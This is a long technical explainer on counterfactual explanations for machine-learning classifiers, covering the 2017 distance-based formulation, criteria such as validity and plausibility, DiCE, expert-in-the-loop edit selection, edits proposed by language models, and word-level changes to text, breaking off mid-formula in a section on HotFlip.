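# Counterfactual explanations in which an expert chooses among proposed changes

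## What a counterfactual explanation is and why an expert is asked to choose

A counterfactual explanation shows how the input to a machine-learning classifier would have to differ for the classifier to give another answer. A classifier takes a description of a case (a row of figures about a loan applicant, a medical image, a customer review) and returns a label, such as "approve" or "refuse", called the prediction. The explanation is a changed version of the case that gets a different prediction, shown with the original so that a reader can compare them.

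The usual example is a loan application. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who applies for a mortgage and is rejected by a classifier that uses her income, credit score, education and age. An ordinary explanation might point to her low credit score. A counterfactual explanation describes changes that would get her the loan, such as $10,000 more income, a new master's degree, or some mixture of the two. Because there is more than one such explanation, a person or a formula has to choose which one Alice sees. Most methods use a formula, but in a smaller group of procedures, a person who knows the field chooses from a set of proposals.

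### The 2017 formulation

The formula that most later work builds on comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They hold the trained classifier fixed and search for the changed input x′ that solves

arg min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, f is the classifier and y′ is the desired prediction. The first term is the prediction loss, the squared gap between the classifier's output for x′ and the target. The second term, d(x, x′), is the distance between the changed input and the original, so it penalises every change to Alice's data. The two terms conflict, because leaving her data unchanged keeps the distance at zero but doesn't get her the loan. The number λ sets the weight of the prediction loss relative to the distance. In practice one solves for x′, raises λ, and repeats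 until the output is close enough to the target.

The choice of d strongly affects which counterfactuals the search returns. Wachter and colleagues showed this with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. They asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. With plain squared Euclidean distance (the sum of squared differences), the search returned students whose race, coded 0 or 1, had become 0.3 or −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search returned unrealistic grade averages instead, changing one student's 3.7 to −1.6 and another's 2.7 to 8.4. This happened because grade averages span a few points and exam scores span tens of points, but the raw distance treats a change of five grade points as equal to a change of five exam points.

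Their preferred distance adds up the absolute changes and divides each by the feature's typical spread in the data, its median absolute deviation (MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

With this distance, the grade averages did not change, and the first student's explanation was a single change, an exam score of 34.0 instead of 39.0. The distance was proposed as a sensible first choice, to be refined for the subject and the task, and someone who knows the subject could help refine it.

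### What makes one counterfactual better than another

The simplest criterion is *validity*, which means that the changed input gets the target prediction. Anyone who can run the classifier can check it. *Proximity* is how close the changed input is to the original by a stated distance, and the law students example shows why the distance must be stated. *Sparsity* is how few features, words or image regions have changed. Proximity and sparsity can conflict. Raising Alice's income by $50,000 changes one feature by a lot, while nudging her income, credit score and age changes three features by a little.

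A counterfactual is *feasible* if the person or thing it describes could get from the original state to the changed one. Advice to become ten years younger is not feasible. Many papers use the term "actionability" instead, which *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) defines as changing only features that a user can feasibly modify. Data alone cannot establish feasibility. *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024) points out that closeness to the data can confirm that a counterfactual resembles some observed person, but not that a particular applicant can become like that person.

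Feasibility matters most for *recourse*, the use of a counterfactual as advice on how to get a better decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, divide Alice's question into what profile would have got her the loan and what actions would have led her to that profile. Answering the first part requires only the classifier, but the second also requires knowing how the features affect one another in the world, which cannot be learned from observational data alone.

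A counterfactual can therefore be hopeless as advice and still be a good explanation. For the Black law students, the 2017 search returned changes of race along with changes of exam score. No student can act on that, but it is direct evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. (The reverse inference fails, as Wachter and colleagues warn: a counterfactual that leaves race alone does not show that race was irrelevant.)

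The last term is *multiplicity*, the existence of many valid counterfactuals for one input. The 2017 search produces them as a side effect, because runs from different random starting points can settle on different solutions. The 2017 paper presents this as an advantage, since a single counterfactual may depend on something the applicant cannot change, and several varied ones give her a better chance of finding one she can use.

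### Three meanings of plausibility

*Plausibility* is the extent to which the changed input could be a real case. The term is troublesome in this literature because researchers measure plausibility in three quite different ways.

Plausibility can be defined by data density. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) call a counterfactual x′ plausible if it could have been drawn from the true distribution of inputs in the target class y⁺, written x′ ~ p(x | y⁺). That distribution is unknown, so researchers use proxies. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) use the average distance from x′ to its five nearest neighbours in the training data.

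Plausibility can also mean agreement with domain rules. Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, write such rules as logical conditions, such as that gender must not change, or that if education goes up, age must go up by at least four years. Both rules restrict how the old state can change into the new one, so they concern feasibility as much as plausibility, and the literature does not clearly separate the two. Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa (2025), in *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints*, give an example that is more purely about plausibility, a rule that forbids a person from being both male and pregnant.

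The remaining meaning is acceptance by a person. One shows somebody the counterfactual and asks.

These measures can easily give different results. If only the sex is changed in a pregnant woman's record, the new record differs from a real one in a single field, so its distance to the nearest neighbours may be small, yet the rule excludes it. *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning* (Kenny and Keane, 2020) gives this example of a bad explanation: "If you earned $1M more, you would get the loan". This advice breaks no rule about sex, age or schooling, but it describes an applicant who would rarely appear in the bank's data.

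Data density can also be a poor guide to which counterfactuals people accept. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, show two counterfactuals for a brain-wave (EEG) recording. One is a real recording from the dataset, within the distribution but far from the original (a distance of 38.29). The other is synthetic and much closer (3.88), but a spike in it puts it outside the distribution. They thought users would probably find neither plausible, but did not test this. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, found that novices doing a game-like task gained more from the closest counterfactuals than from ones restricted to the training data. People with no working model of a domain may judge plausibility more by similarity than by probability. Specialists have such a model, so the finding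 may not apply to them.

### Faithfulness concerns the classifier

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation, or a set of them, represents what the classifier responds to. *Plausibility* concerns how an explanation relates to the world or the reader. An explanation can have either quality without the other. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes this point from Jacovi and Goldberg, along with their view that faithfulness comes in degrees.

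Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it fits p(x | y⁺), the true distribution of the target class, and faithful if it fits p_θ(x | y⁺), the distribution that the classifier, with parameters θ, has learned for that class. They measure faithfulness by generating sample inputs from the classifier and computing how far the counterfactual lies from them.

Their example also shows how wide multiplicity can be. They trained a simple network to read handwritten digits, took an image of a 9 that it classified correctly, and used three methods to turn it into a 7. All three results were valid, and the network gave each a very high probability of being a 7. The one from the 2017 method was almost indistinguishable from the original 9, and another looked like a 9 with interference. Only the third looked much like a 7, and its method relied on a second, generative model trained to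 produce realistic digits. The image's realism may therefore come more from the generative model than from the network being explained. Because all three results are valid, validity can't be used to determine which is most faithful to the network. If a classifier has learned its task badly, an unrealistic counterfactual may be the accurate one.

### Why automatic search returns odd results

The nearly invisible change from 9 to 7 is to be expected, because the 2017 objective is, up to details, the one researchers use to build adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to fool a classifier. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identified conditions under which popular counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual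 Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, describes an applicant who would get a loan if her salary were €5,000 higher and she had one fewer outstanding loan, but also if she entered two more pets on the form than she owns. Freiesleben argues that an adversarial example must be misclassified, and the formula has no term for that because the correct classification usually comes from a human.

Some odd counterfactuals come from regions where the classifier had no training data. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path links it to a correctly classified training case of the same predicted class without crossing a decision boundary. Unjustified counterfactuals lie in isolated pockets that are artefacts of training, so a physician shown one would have an explanation that no known case supports. The researchers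 drew a circle around each test case, extending to the nearest correctly classified training case of another class, and sampled inside it. Depending on the dataset and classifier, between 29 and 81 per cent of the test cases had unjustified counterfactuals within the circle. When three existing methods were applied to the cases most at risk, the share of their counterfactuals that were justified ranged from 63 to 100 per cent.

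Impossible combinations arise more simply, because a distance that adds up changes feature by feature treats the features as independent. The search can therefore propose a master's degree that takes no time to earn, a house with 2.312 rooms, which Keane and colleagues mention, or lowering one's risk of diabetes by altering sex, age or pregnancy status, which Bobek and colleagues cite. Unless someone marks a feature as immutable, the search will change it whenever that is the shortest way across the boundary.

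### Repairs that nobody tried on people

The usual fix has been to add terms or constraints to the formula. For instance, in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt and Hammer (2020) required each counterfactual to lie where the data are dense. They confirmed that their counterfactuals did so, but left it to future work to test whether people find them plausible. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) finds that other methods tie plausibility to proximity, to how representative a case is of its domain, or to prototypes, which are typical members of a class.

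Keane and colleagues surveyed 100 such methods in 2021 and concluded that most claims of plausibility rested on intuition. Only 25 of the 100 method papers had tested their method on users, and only 7 had compared it with another method in a user study. (The abstract's figure of 21 per cent seems to be the same 25 papers divided by all 117 surveyed.) The computational checks offered in place of user tests tended to be circular. A method built to stay within the distribution counted as plausible because its output stayed within the distribution. Even sparsity, which was widely praised, had little evidence to support it. When other researchers varied the number of changed features, people rated explanations with two or three changes well above those with one.

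The complaint still holds. Liedeker and colleagues compared seven standard metrics with ratings from 167 lay participants. Across the three datasets, only one metric correlated significantly with overall perceived quality, and the correlation was weak (r = 0.31). How well the metrics match specialists' judgement is still an open question.

If the formulas approximate human judgement poorly, an expert can judge the proposed changes directly. An expert knows which features change together, which changes a given person could make, and what else would follow from them. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) gives the example of a recommended job that pays more but has worse health insurance. The classifier has no feature for the insurance, so no distance computed from its features will reflect the loss. At the email-marketing firm that Bobek and colleagues worked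 with, a proposed change to a campaign could produce the desired classification but violate the client's brand guidelines.

Some of this knowledge can be written into rules beforehand, but Bobek and colleagues note that methods addressing plausibility typically don't let experts adjust the constraints. Users also don't always have the knowledge. *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* cautions that constraints set by users work when they have a strong grasp of both the data and the people it describes.

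### Choosing, writing and rating

In *expert selection*, a person with domain knowledge picks from what the system proposes, and the classifier does not change. A *candidate edit* is one proposed change, such as to a word, a feature value or an image region, which the expert may accept or reject. The *candidate set* is everything the system shows the expert at one time, whether single edits or finished counterfactuals.

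People can also write counterfactuals by hand. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu et al., 2024) describes projects in which annotators rewrote texts with as few edits as possible so that the label changed, and colleagues cross-checked the results. In one project, each text took four to five minutes to write and verify, and cost about 80 cents. Annotators can use any wording, but they work towards the label that a reader would give, so someone still has to run the classifier to learn whether the new text is valid.

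People can also rate finished counterfactuals, as participants did in a study by Liedeker and colleagues. For *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), 206 respondents rated counterfactuals in 30 scenarios. Ratings show what people think of an explanation, but they come too late to change it.

An expert who chooses among proposed changes shapes the explanation, and the system can check every proposal against the classifier. However, the expert can't choose a good change that the system never proposed.

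## How the procedure works, from proposed changes to the expert's choice

The procedure is a loop in which a program proposes changes, the classifier scores them, and the expert chooses among them until the prediction flips. Published systems differ in how much they show at once and in whether the expert sees single edits or finished counterfactuals. The version with single edits runs like this:

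1. Generate candidate edits to the current version of the input, which at the start is the original.
2. Apply each edit separately, run the classifier on the result, and record the new score.
3. Remove edits that the expert has already rejected, rank the rest, and show a shortlist with the scores.
4. Let the expert accept one edit, reject any number of them, or undo an edit accepted earlier.
5. Update the current version accordingly.
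6. Test whether the classifier now gives the target prediction. If it does, stop and show the result beside the original.
7. If it does not, return to step 1, or stop without a counterfactual when no acceptable edit remains.

The scoring in step 2 has to run again in every round because the effect of one edit can depend on the others. A higher income might not help a loan applicant until she has cleared a debt, and then be enough to get her approved. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes a tool called Feature Space Navigator that shows these interactions. Each feature has a slider, coloured to show the score the model would give at each value. The user can move only one slider at a time, and the tool recomputes the colours on all of them after each move. The user stops when satisfied, which may be before or after the model's decision flips.

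Step 6 can require more than a change in the predicted label. *TIGTEC* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2023), a method for editing text, accepts a counterfactual only if the classifier gives the target class a probability of at least 1/k plus a margin, where k is the number of classes. With two classes and a margin of 0.2, that probability must be at least 70 per cent.

Their method can also undo edits automatically. It keeps the candidates that failed to flip the prediction in a queue, ranked by a score that combines the target probability with the distance from the original text. Each round starts from the best-ranked candidate, which may be an earlier version of the text. The search can therefore abandon edits that looked good at first, unlike a greedy search, which takes the best edit at each step and never goes back.

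### A patient with a high risk score

An invented classifier shows how the expert's choices change the result. It scores a patient's risk from systolic blood pressure (BP), body-mass index (BMI), age and weekly hours of exercise:

risk score = 0.05 (BP − 140) + 0.10 (BMI − 27) + 0.04 (age − 50) − 0.3 (exercise hours)

A score above 0 means high risk. A 60-year-old patient with a BP of 160, a BMI of 32 and one hour of exercise scores 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 1.6. The program proposes four changes.

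| Candidate edit | Change in score | Score after this edit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Age from 60 to 15 | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| BP from 160 to 130 | −1.5 | 0.1 |
| BMI from 32 to 25 | −0.7 | 0.9 |
| Exercise from 1 hour to 2 | −0.3 | 1.3 |

A greedy search chooses the change that produces the largest drop, which sets the age to 15, and stops at −0.2. The result is valid and sparse but not feasible.

A physician rejects the age edit and accepts the BP edit, which brings the score to 0.1. That is still high risk, so the loop continues. Either of the two remaining edits would lower the score enough, BMI to −0.6 and exercise to −0.2. The physician picks exercise, perhaps because reaching a BMI of 25 would require the patient to lose more than a fifth of their body weight, and the loop stops.

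Both counterfactuals are valid and lead to the same score. The physician's version is feasible but less sparse, since it makes two changes instead of one. It also no longer shows that the classifier uses age.

Accepting edits in some orders can leave unnecessary ones in place. If the physician had accepted exercise, then BMI, then BP, the score would have gone from 1.3 to 0.6 to −0.9. Either exercise or BMI could then return to its original value, and the prediction would still be flipped. A well-designed program checks for this at the end by trying to remove each accepted edit.

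### Greedy search for single edits

The greedy search in the patient example is a small version of the one that Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) applied to images in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*. They wanted to explain why a network labels a photograph as one class, such as a crested auklet, and not another, such as a red-faced cormorant. Changing pixels directly is unlikely to give an interpretable picture, so they took a second image, the distractor, which the network already labels as a cormorant, and copied pieces of it into the auklet photograph.

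The copying happens inside the network. The first part of the network, f, turns an image into a grid of cells, each a list of numbers that summarises one area of the picture. The second part, g, computes the class scores from the grid. If I is the original image and I′ the distractor, the edited grid is

f(I*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)

In this formula, a contains a 1 for every cell to replace and a 0 for every cell to keep, P rearranges the distractor's cells so that any of them can go into any position, and ∘ multiplies cell by cell. The ideal solution replaces as few cells as possible while g still gives the target class. Finding it exactly is impractical because a 16 by 16 grid allows 65,536 single replacements, and the number of combinations grows steeply with each further edit.

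Goyal and colleagues therefore looked for one edit at a time. Their program tries every cell of the distractor in every position of the original, runs g on each result, and keeps the replacement that gives the target class the highest log-probability. It then repeats the search without the cells it has used, until the target class scores higher than the original class. The bird photographs have a 7 by 7 grid, so the first round takes 49 × 49 = 2,401 runs of g. A faster variant uses fractions instead of 0s and 1s and finds them by gradient descent. It reached the same solution as the full search in about 80 per cent of cases.

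For an additive score like the patient's, taking the largest drop each time gives the fewest edits. Neural networks are not additive, so two replacements may do little separately but flip the prediction together, and a greedy search can miss both.

The number of edits depends heavily on the task. Handwritten digits needed 2.67 edits on average and Sanskrit characters 1.46. Birds needed 7.4 when the researchers picked the target species at random and 5.3 when they picked a similar species. An expert who approved every edit would face about seven shortlists for each bird when the target species was random.

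The expert would have good reason to object to some of those edits. In one example, the search replaced a bird's head with the long legs of the distractor. The edited regions lay on the birds 97 per cent of the time, but marked the same body part in both birds only 20 per cent of the time. The composite picture can also mislead, because it only illustrates the edit, and the network classified the edited grid rather than the composite.

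No person takes part in this search, but adding one would be simple. The program already scores every replacement to find the best, so it could show an ornithologist the ten best without extra queries. The ornithologist could then reject any that replace a head with legs.

### Diverse sets of finished counterfactuals

DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) produces several complete counterfactuals at once. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, designed it for tables of data, and it remains a standard baseline in work such as *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026). It extends the 2017 formula, which rewards a flipped prediction and a short distance, with a term that rewards variety. For an input x, a desired class y and k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ, it solves

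arg min over c₁, …, cₖ: (1/k) Σᵢ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σᵢ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

with f again standing for the whole classifier. The prediction loss is a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z · logit(f(c))), where the logit is the classifier's raw output and z is 1 or −1 according to the desired class. The loss falls to zero once the raw output is at least 1 on the desired side, which corresponds to a probability of about 73 per cent. A squared loss would keep pulling the output towards certainty and so encourage larger changes than the flip requires.

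The distance divides each change in a numeric feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, as in the 2017 paper, and counts any change of category as 1. Mothilal and colleagues admit that this ignores how hard each change is to make, since earning a new degree is much harder than making most other changes of category.

Variety enters through det(K), the determinant of a k-by-k matrix that records how similar the counterfactuals are to one another:

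K_ij = 1 / (1 + dist(c_i, c_j))

Two identical counterfactuals have a distance of 0 and a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as the distance grows. For a set of two, the determinant is 1 − K₁₂², where K₁₂ is their similarity. It is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1, and about 0.94 at a distance of 3, so the reward for moving them apart levels off quickly. In a larger set, a single pair of duplicates makes the determinant 0.

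In the patient's case, suppose that distance is the number of features on which two counterfactuals differ. "BP 130 and exercise 2" differs from "BP 130 and BMI 25" on two features, so the diversity term gives that pair a score of 1 − 1/9 = 0.89. "BP 130 and exercise 2" differs from "age 15" on three features, and that pair scores 0.94. The pair with the impossible age scores higher because the term measures only how different the options are, so someone has to judge whether they are any good.

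The program starts from k random points and adjusts them together by gradient descent, for at most 5,000 steps. It then resets numerical features that changed only slightly to their original values, one at a time, as long as the prediction stays flipped. Mothilal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1 after trying a range of values. Users can limit a feature's range or forbid changes to it.

On four datasets about income, credit and bail, nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even in sets of ten. Running a single-counterfactual search from ten random starting points did much worse on the bail data, where most of the results were duplicates or invalid. Because of this variety, DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the original than those of methods without the diversity term.

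Validity is not this high in every setting. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports 100 per cent on two credit datasets but between 68 and 99 per cent on hospital triage records. In *UGCE*, Fragkathoulas and Pitoura (2025) ran a genetic-algorithm version of DiCE against random forests, which are classifiers built from many decision trees. This version found a counterfactual for 52 per cent of the cases in a German credit dataset, with large variation between runs, and for about 1 per cent in a large census dataset.

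Valid and varied counterfactuals can still be infeasible. In the income data, nearly 80 per cent of the counterfactuals changed the person's education, and over a third of those changes were infeasible. Most of the infeasible changes gave the person a degree without making them older. Mothilal and colleagues removed such cases with a filter after the search. They expected a domain expert or the user to say which features must stay fixed, and left experiments with people for future work.

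An expert who picks one counterfactual from a set also discards the information in the others. Mothilal and colleagues tested how informative whole sets are, using a simple program in place of a human reader. The program gives each new case the label of the nearest example among the original case and its counterfactuals. On the income data, with four counterfactuals, it had an F1 score (a measure that combines false alarms and misses) of 0.44 out of 1 for identifying nearby cases that the classifier would put in the higher-income class. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model around one prediction, scored 0.19. The test did not measure whether people learn from such sets in the same way.

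### Choosing at every step or once at the end

Goyal's search suits an expert who chooses step by step, and DiCE suits one who chooses once among finished counterfactuals. The difference shows in a case from the income data. The original is a single woman of 22 with a high-school education who works 45 hours a week in a service job, and the classifier predicts a low income. DiCE offered four counterfactuals:

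- a married man of 65 with a master's degree
- a self-employed woman of 34 with a doctorate
- a married woman of 47 in a white-collar job, working 33 hours a week
- a married woman, still 22, with a professional degree, working 57 hours a week

An expert who sees finished cases can tell at once that the last one is odd. A professional degree and longer hours are each reasonable proposals for this woman, but she is unlikely to manage both by the age of 22. Someone approving one edit at a time might have accepted each of them and noticed the problem only at the end. Finished counterfactuals are also all valid, meaning that they change the classifier's prediction as required, whereas most intermediate versions in a stepwise search are not.

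An expert who chooses at the end has to accept or reject each set of changes as a whole. If the doctorate and self-employment seem right but the twelve extra years do not, the prediction may no longer flip once the change of age is removed. Stepwise choice lets the expert reject only the objectionable change and keep the rest. The search then concentrates on the remaining options, but the expert has to make more decisions.

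Several systems combine the two. In *DECE* (2020), a visual tool, the user sets the number of counterfactuals and the maximum number of changed features, and can lock a feature or limit its range before comparing the finished counterfactuals. Fragkathoulas and Pitoura's UGCE shows one finished counterfactual at a time. A user who rejects it adds or changes a constraint, for example that a feature may only increase. UGCE keeps a population of candidates and improves it by combining and altering the best ones. After a rejection, it repairs the candidates that break the new constraint and continues from there, whereas other interactive tools start again from the original input.

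De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, mix the two more thoroughly. Their system is for the people affected by a decision, not for outside experts, and each option is a complete plan of action that would overturn the decision. The user picks a favourite from two to four plans. The system then applies only the first action of that plan and proposes new plans from the resulting state, so the user compares whole plans but commits to one action at a time. The system uses these choices to estimate how difficult each kind of change is for this user, and after a fixed number of rounds it computes a final plan from the estimate. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) describes a related interface in which the user rates one finished plan from "Terrible" to "Great" and then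 accepts it or asks for another.

### Edits proposed by a language model

A language model is a convenient source of proposed changes for text, which has no grid of cells or list of numerical features. The user gives the model the text, the current label and the target label, and asks for a minimal rewrite. The model returns a finished counterfactual. To let an expert choose step by step, a program can compare the rewrite with the original and list each changed phrase as a separate candidate edit.

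The language model is usually not the classifier being explained, so it has no direct information about which words affect the classifier's label. In *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, McAleese and Keane (2024) measured how often edits by GPT-4 Turbo changed the label given by a smaller model, BERT. The edits succeeded 88 per cent of the time when BERT classified short film reviews as positive or negative, but only 42 per cent of the time when it classified whether a sentence answered a question. An older method that uses the classifier's internal gradients to swap individual words succeeded 96 and 99 per cent of the time, respectively, though its texts scored worse on an automatic measure of fluency.

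A language model can also act as the classifier and propose edits to flip its own prediction. It might do better here, since it is predicting its own behaviour. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten open models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families. Each model classified a text, was then told to change it minimally so that the label would flip, and classified its own rewrite. The tasks were to classify the sentiment of film reviews and to judge whether one statement follows from another (inference). With the plain version of the prompt, the share of rewrites that flipped the prediction was as follows for six of the models.

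| Model | Film reviews | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 1 billion parameters | 3% | 22% |
| LLaMA, 8 billion | 80% | 65% |
| LLaMA, 70 billion | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 94% | 94% |

Across all settings, each doubling in model size went with a gain of about 12 percentage points. Kalyvas and colleagues call this share "faithfulness", but it measures validity. Both model families date from 2024, and the trend suggests that larger and newer models would flip their own predictions even more often.

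The wording of the request affected the proposals. One prompt had the models list the words responsible for their prediction and then change only those. With this prompt, the largest Qwen model's rewrites of film reviews stayed closer to the original text (0.89 against 0.78 on a scale to 1), and more of the changes fell on words that human annotators had marked as relevant (60 per cent against 54), but the share that flipped the prediction fell from 94 to 83 per cent. Some smaller models, however, flipped the prediction more often with this prompt. Because a proposal can look better to a human but work less well on the classifier, the program has to test every proposal before the expert sees it.

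A model can also achieve a high flip rate by making much larger edits than necessary. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested this with small tables of data, such as the age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol of a heart patient. They obtained the model's prediction for every possible combination of values, so they knew the smallest change that would flip it. When asked only for a counterfactual, OpenAI's o3 model produced a valid one every time, but on the heart data it overshot the nearest valid case by half the full span of the dataset on average. To make a house expensive, it often set every feature to its maximum. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the models often made changes too small to flip the prediction. On the income data, average validity over seven models fell from 97 to 36 per cent.

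These results fit those of Kalyvas and colleagues, who found that rewrites stayed close to the original text. They could compare a rewrite only with the original, not with the smallest edit that would have worked, because nobody can list all possible texts. The two studies differ on model size. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, and much of the improvement Kalyvas and colleagues measured came below that size.

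One remedy is to include the classifier's output in the next request to the language model, as *iFlip* (2026) does over several rounds. The language model proposes an edit, receives feedback on it (the classifier's confidence, the words that contributed most to its prediction, or a comment in plain language), and tries again until the label flips. The request could also include an expert's reasons for rejecting an edit.

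### Where the loop breaks

The proposed changes may not include the best one. In the patient's case, lowering BP to 130 leaves the score at 0.1, so the physician has to add a second change. Lowering it to 127 would have been enough alone, with a score of −0.05, but the physician never saw this feasible and sparse counterfactual because the program proposed a round number. De Toni and colleagues similarly criticize methods that ask users to choose from a large fixed pool, because the pool may contain no option that is easy for the person concerned. They describe a loan applicant whom the system advises to cut monthly expenses, when those expenses are medical bills from a recent illness that doesn't appear in the bank's profile. Letting the expert enter a value, as the sliders of Feature Space Navigator do, solves the problem of round numbers but doesn't add features missing from the profile.

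Steps that are each acceptable can add up to an unacceptable result, as with the 22-year-old and her professional degree. De Toni and colleagues give a numerical example. Two features, A and B, both start at 1, and the plan is to raise each to 2. Raising A costs 1, and raising B costs 0.5 plus the current value of A. Raising B first costs 1.5 and raising A then costs 1, for a total of 2.5. If A goes up first, raising B costs 2.5 and the total is 3.5. An expert who judges each step against the original input will count 2.5 for either order. Showing the expert the whole current version at every step helps, as does a final veto with the option to undo.

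Sometimes no acceptable combination of edits flips the prediction. If the physician also rejects the BP edit because the patient can't tolerate the medication, the remaining edits lower the score only to 0.6. With four proposed edits, a program can establish this by trying every combination. *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023) does the same on a larger scale. It tries to list every case a person could reach under the stated constraints and runs the classifier on each. If none flips the prediction, the method concludes that no recourse exists, unless it could list only part of the set, in which case it reaches no conclusion.

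That caution is necessary, because a failed search does not prove that no path exists. When Fragkathoulas and Pitoura let their program continue from its earlier candidates after a change of constraints, it found counterfactuals for 48 per cent of the cases in the bail data and 57 per cent in the large census dataset. When it started afresh, it found them for 93 and almost 100 per cent. The continued search had got stuck among its old candidates. It was faster, taking 22 minutes instead of 58 on the census data, but an expert might have concluded that the classifier would never change its answer. (The researchers scripted the constraints, so no real user met this problem.)

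Some constraints are also much harder to satisfy than others. When Fragkathoulas and Pitoura allowed one feature to move in only one direction, the success rate fell below 55 per cent on all five datasets, and to 16 per cent on the bail data. An ordinary rule such as "age can only go up" may therefore remove most of the counterfactuals the program would have found.

Fatigue is harder to quantify. Mothilal and colleagues suggested that a larger set might make choosing harder but did not test it, and De Toni and colleagues limit their menus to a handful of options because people can properly compare only a few at a time. Stepwise choice multiplies the burden, since seven rounds of five options require up to 35 judgements for one explanation. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), a study of interactive explanations for image classifiers, participants at times found the controls confusing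 or inconvenient. The study recommends limiting the range of options and providing a good static view for people who would rather not interact. In an expert-selection system, that view could show the best counterfactual the program can find under its existing constraints.

The order of the shortlist can steer the choice too, especially if a tired expert takes the first option that seems acceptable. UGCE shows the candidate with the best weighted mix of proximity, sparsity and a flipped prediction, using weights chosen by a designer. De Toni and colleagues select the options whose comparison should reveal most about the user's preferences, which may not be the options the user would like best. In the patient's case, once the physician has accepted the BP edit, a list sorted by largest drop in score puts BMI above exercise. A physician who takes the first acceptable option will then tell the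 patient to lose a fifth of their weight. A list sorted by the smallest drop that still completes the flip would start with one more hour of exercise.

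## Choosing word changes for text classifiers

Changing a single word can flip a text's label and can also ruin the text. Robeer, Bex and Feelders (2021), in *Generating Realistic Natural Language Counterfactuals*, illustrate this with the sentence "I loved how the police helped me solve my case", which gets a positive sentiment label. Changing "loved" to "hated" turns the label negative, and so does deleting words until only "I how the solve case" remains. Both changes are valid, but nobody would write the sentence left by the deletions. Replacing "police" with "men" also turns the label negative and leaves good English, but the writer is as pleased as before.

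Searching for such changes is harder in text than in tables because words are discrete. An income can rise a dollar at a time, but there is nothing halfway between "loved" and "hated", so a program can't simply follow a gradient from one text to the next. Distance between texts is also hard to define, because the size of an edit doesn't show how much it changes the meaning. Deleting "no" from "no nodules" removes only two letters but reverses a radiologist's finding, while replacing "physician" with "doctor" changes most of the word and keeps the meaning.

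Word changes must also fit professional usage. Robeer and colleagues count a counterfactual as realistic if one could not tell it apart from other texts in its domain, so a realistic film review differs from a realistic tweet. Clinical text leaves less room for error than either. *Counterfactual Explanations for Domain Specific NLP Systems*, a master's dissertation by Benoit Cea (2026), includes an edited Spanish radiology report in which the program apparently changed "árbol traqueo-bronquial" (the windpipe and its branches) to "Elemento arquial". A radiologist would recognize that "arquial" is not a Spanish word, but a lay reader might take it for jargon.

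### Replacing one word at a time

SparCAssist is a tool for developers who want to know, before they deploy a text classifier, whether small changes to a text will mislead it. Zhang, Setty and Anand (2022), in *SparCAssist*, demonstrate it on film reviews. It works as follows:

1. The user uploads a classifier and a dataset, and the tool draws a review at random.
2. A separate model called ExPred marks the *rationale*, the words it treats as evidence for the label. The user can keep these words or mark others.
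3. The user picks one sentence that contains rationale words.
4. The tool tries replacements for the rationale words in that sentence and keeps the single replacement that brings the classifier closest to the other label.
5. It repeats step 4 until the prediction flips or it has replaced five words, a limit that Zhang and colleagues set from experience.
6. The user rates the result.

The tool has two ways of finding replacements. The first is HotFlip, a method from research on adversarial examples. A neural classifier represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding. Let L be the loss for the alternative label, which is low when the classifier favours that label. If a new word v takes the place of the word at position i, the loss changes by roughly

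(e_v − e_i) · ∂L/∂e_i

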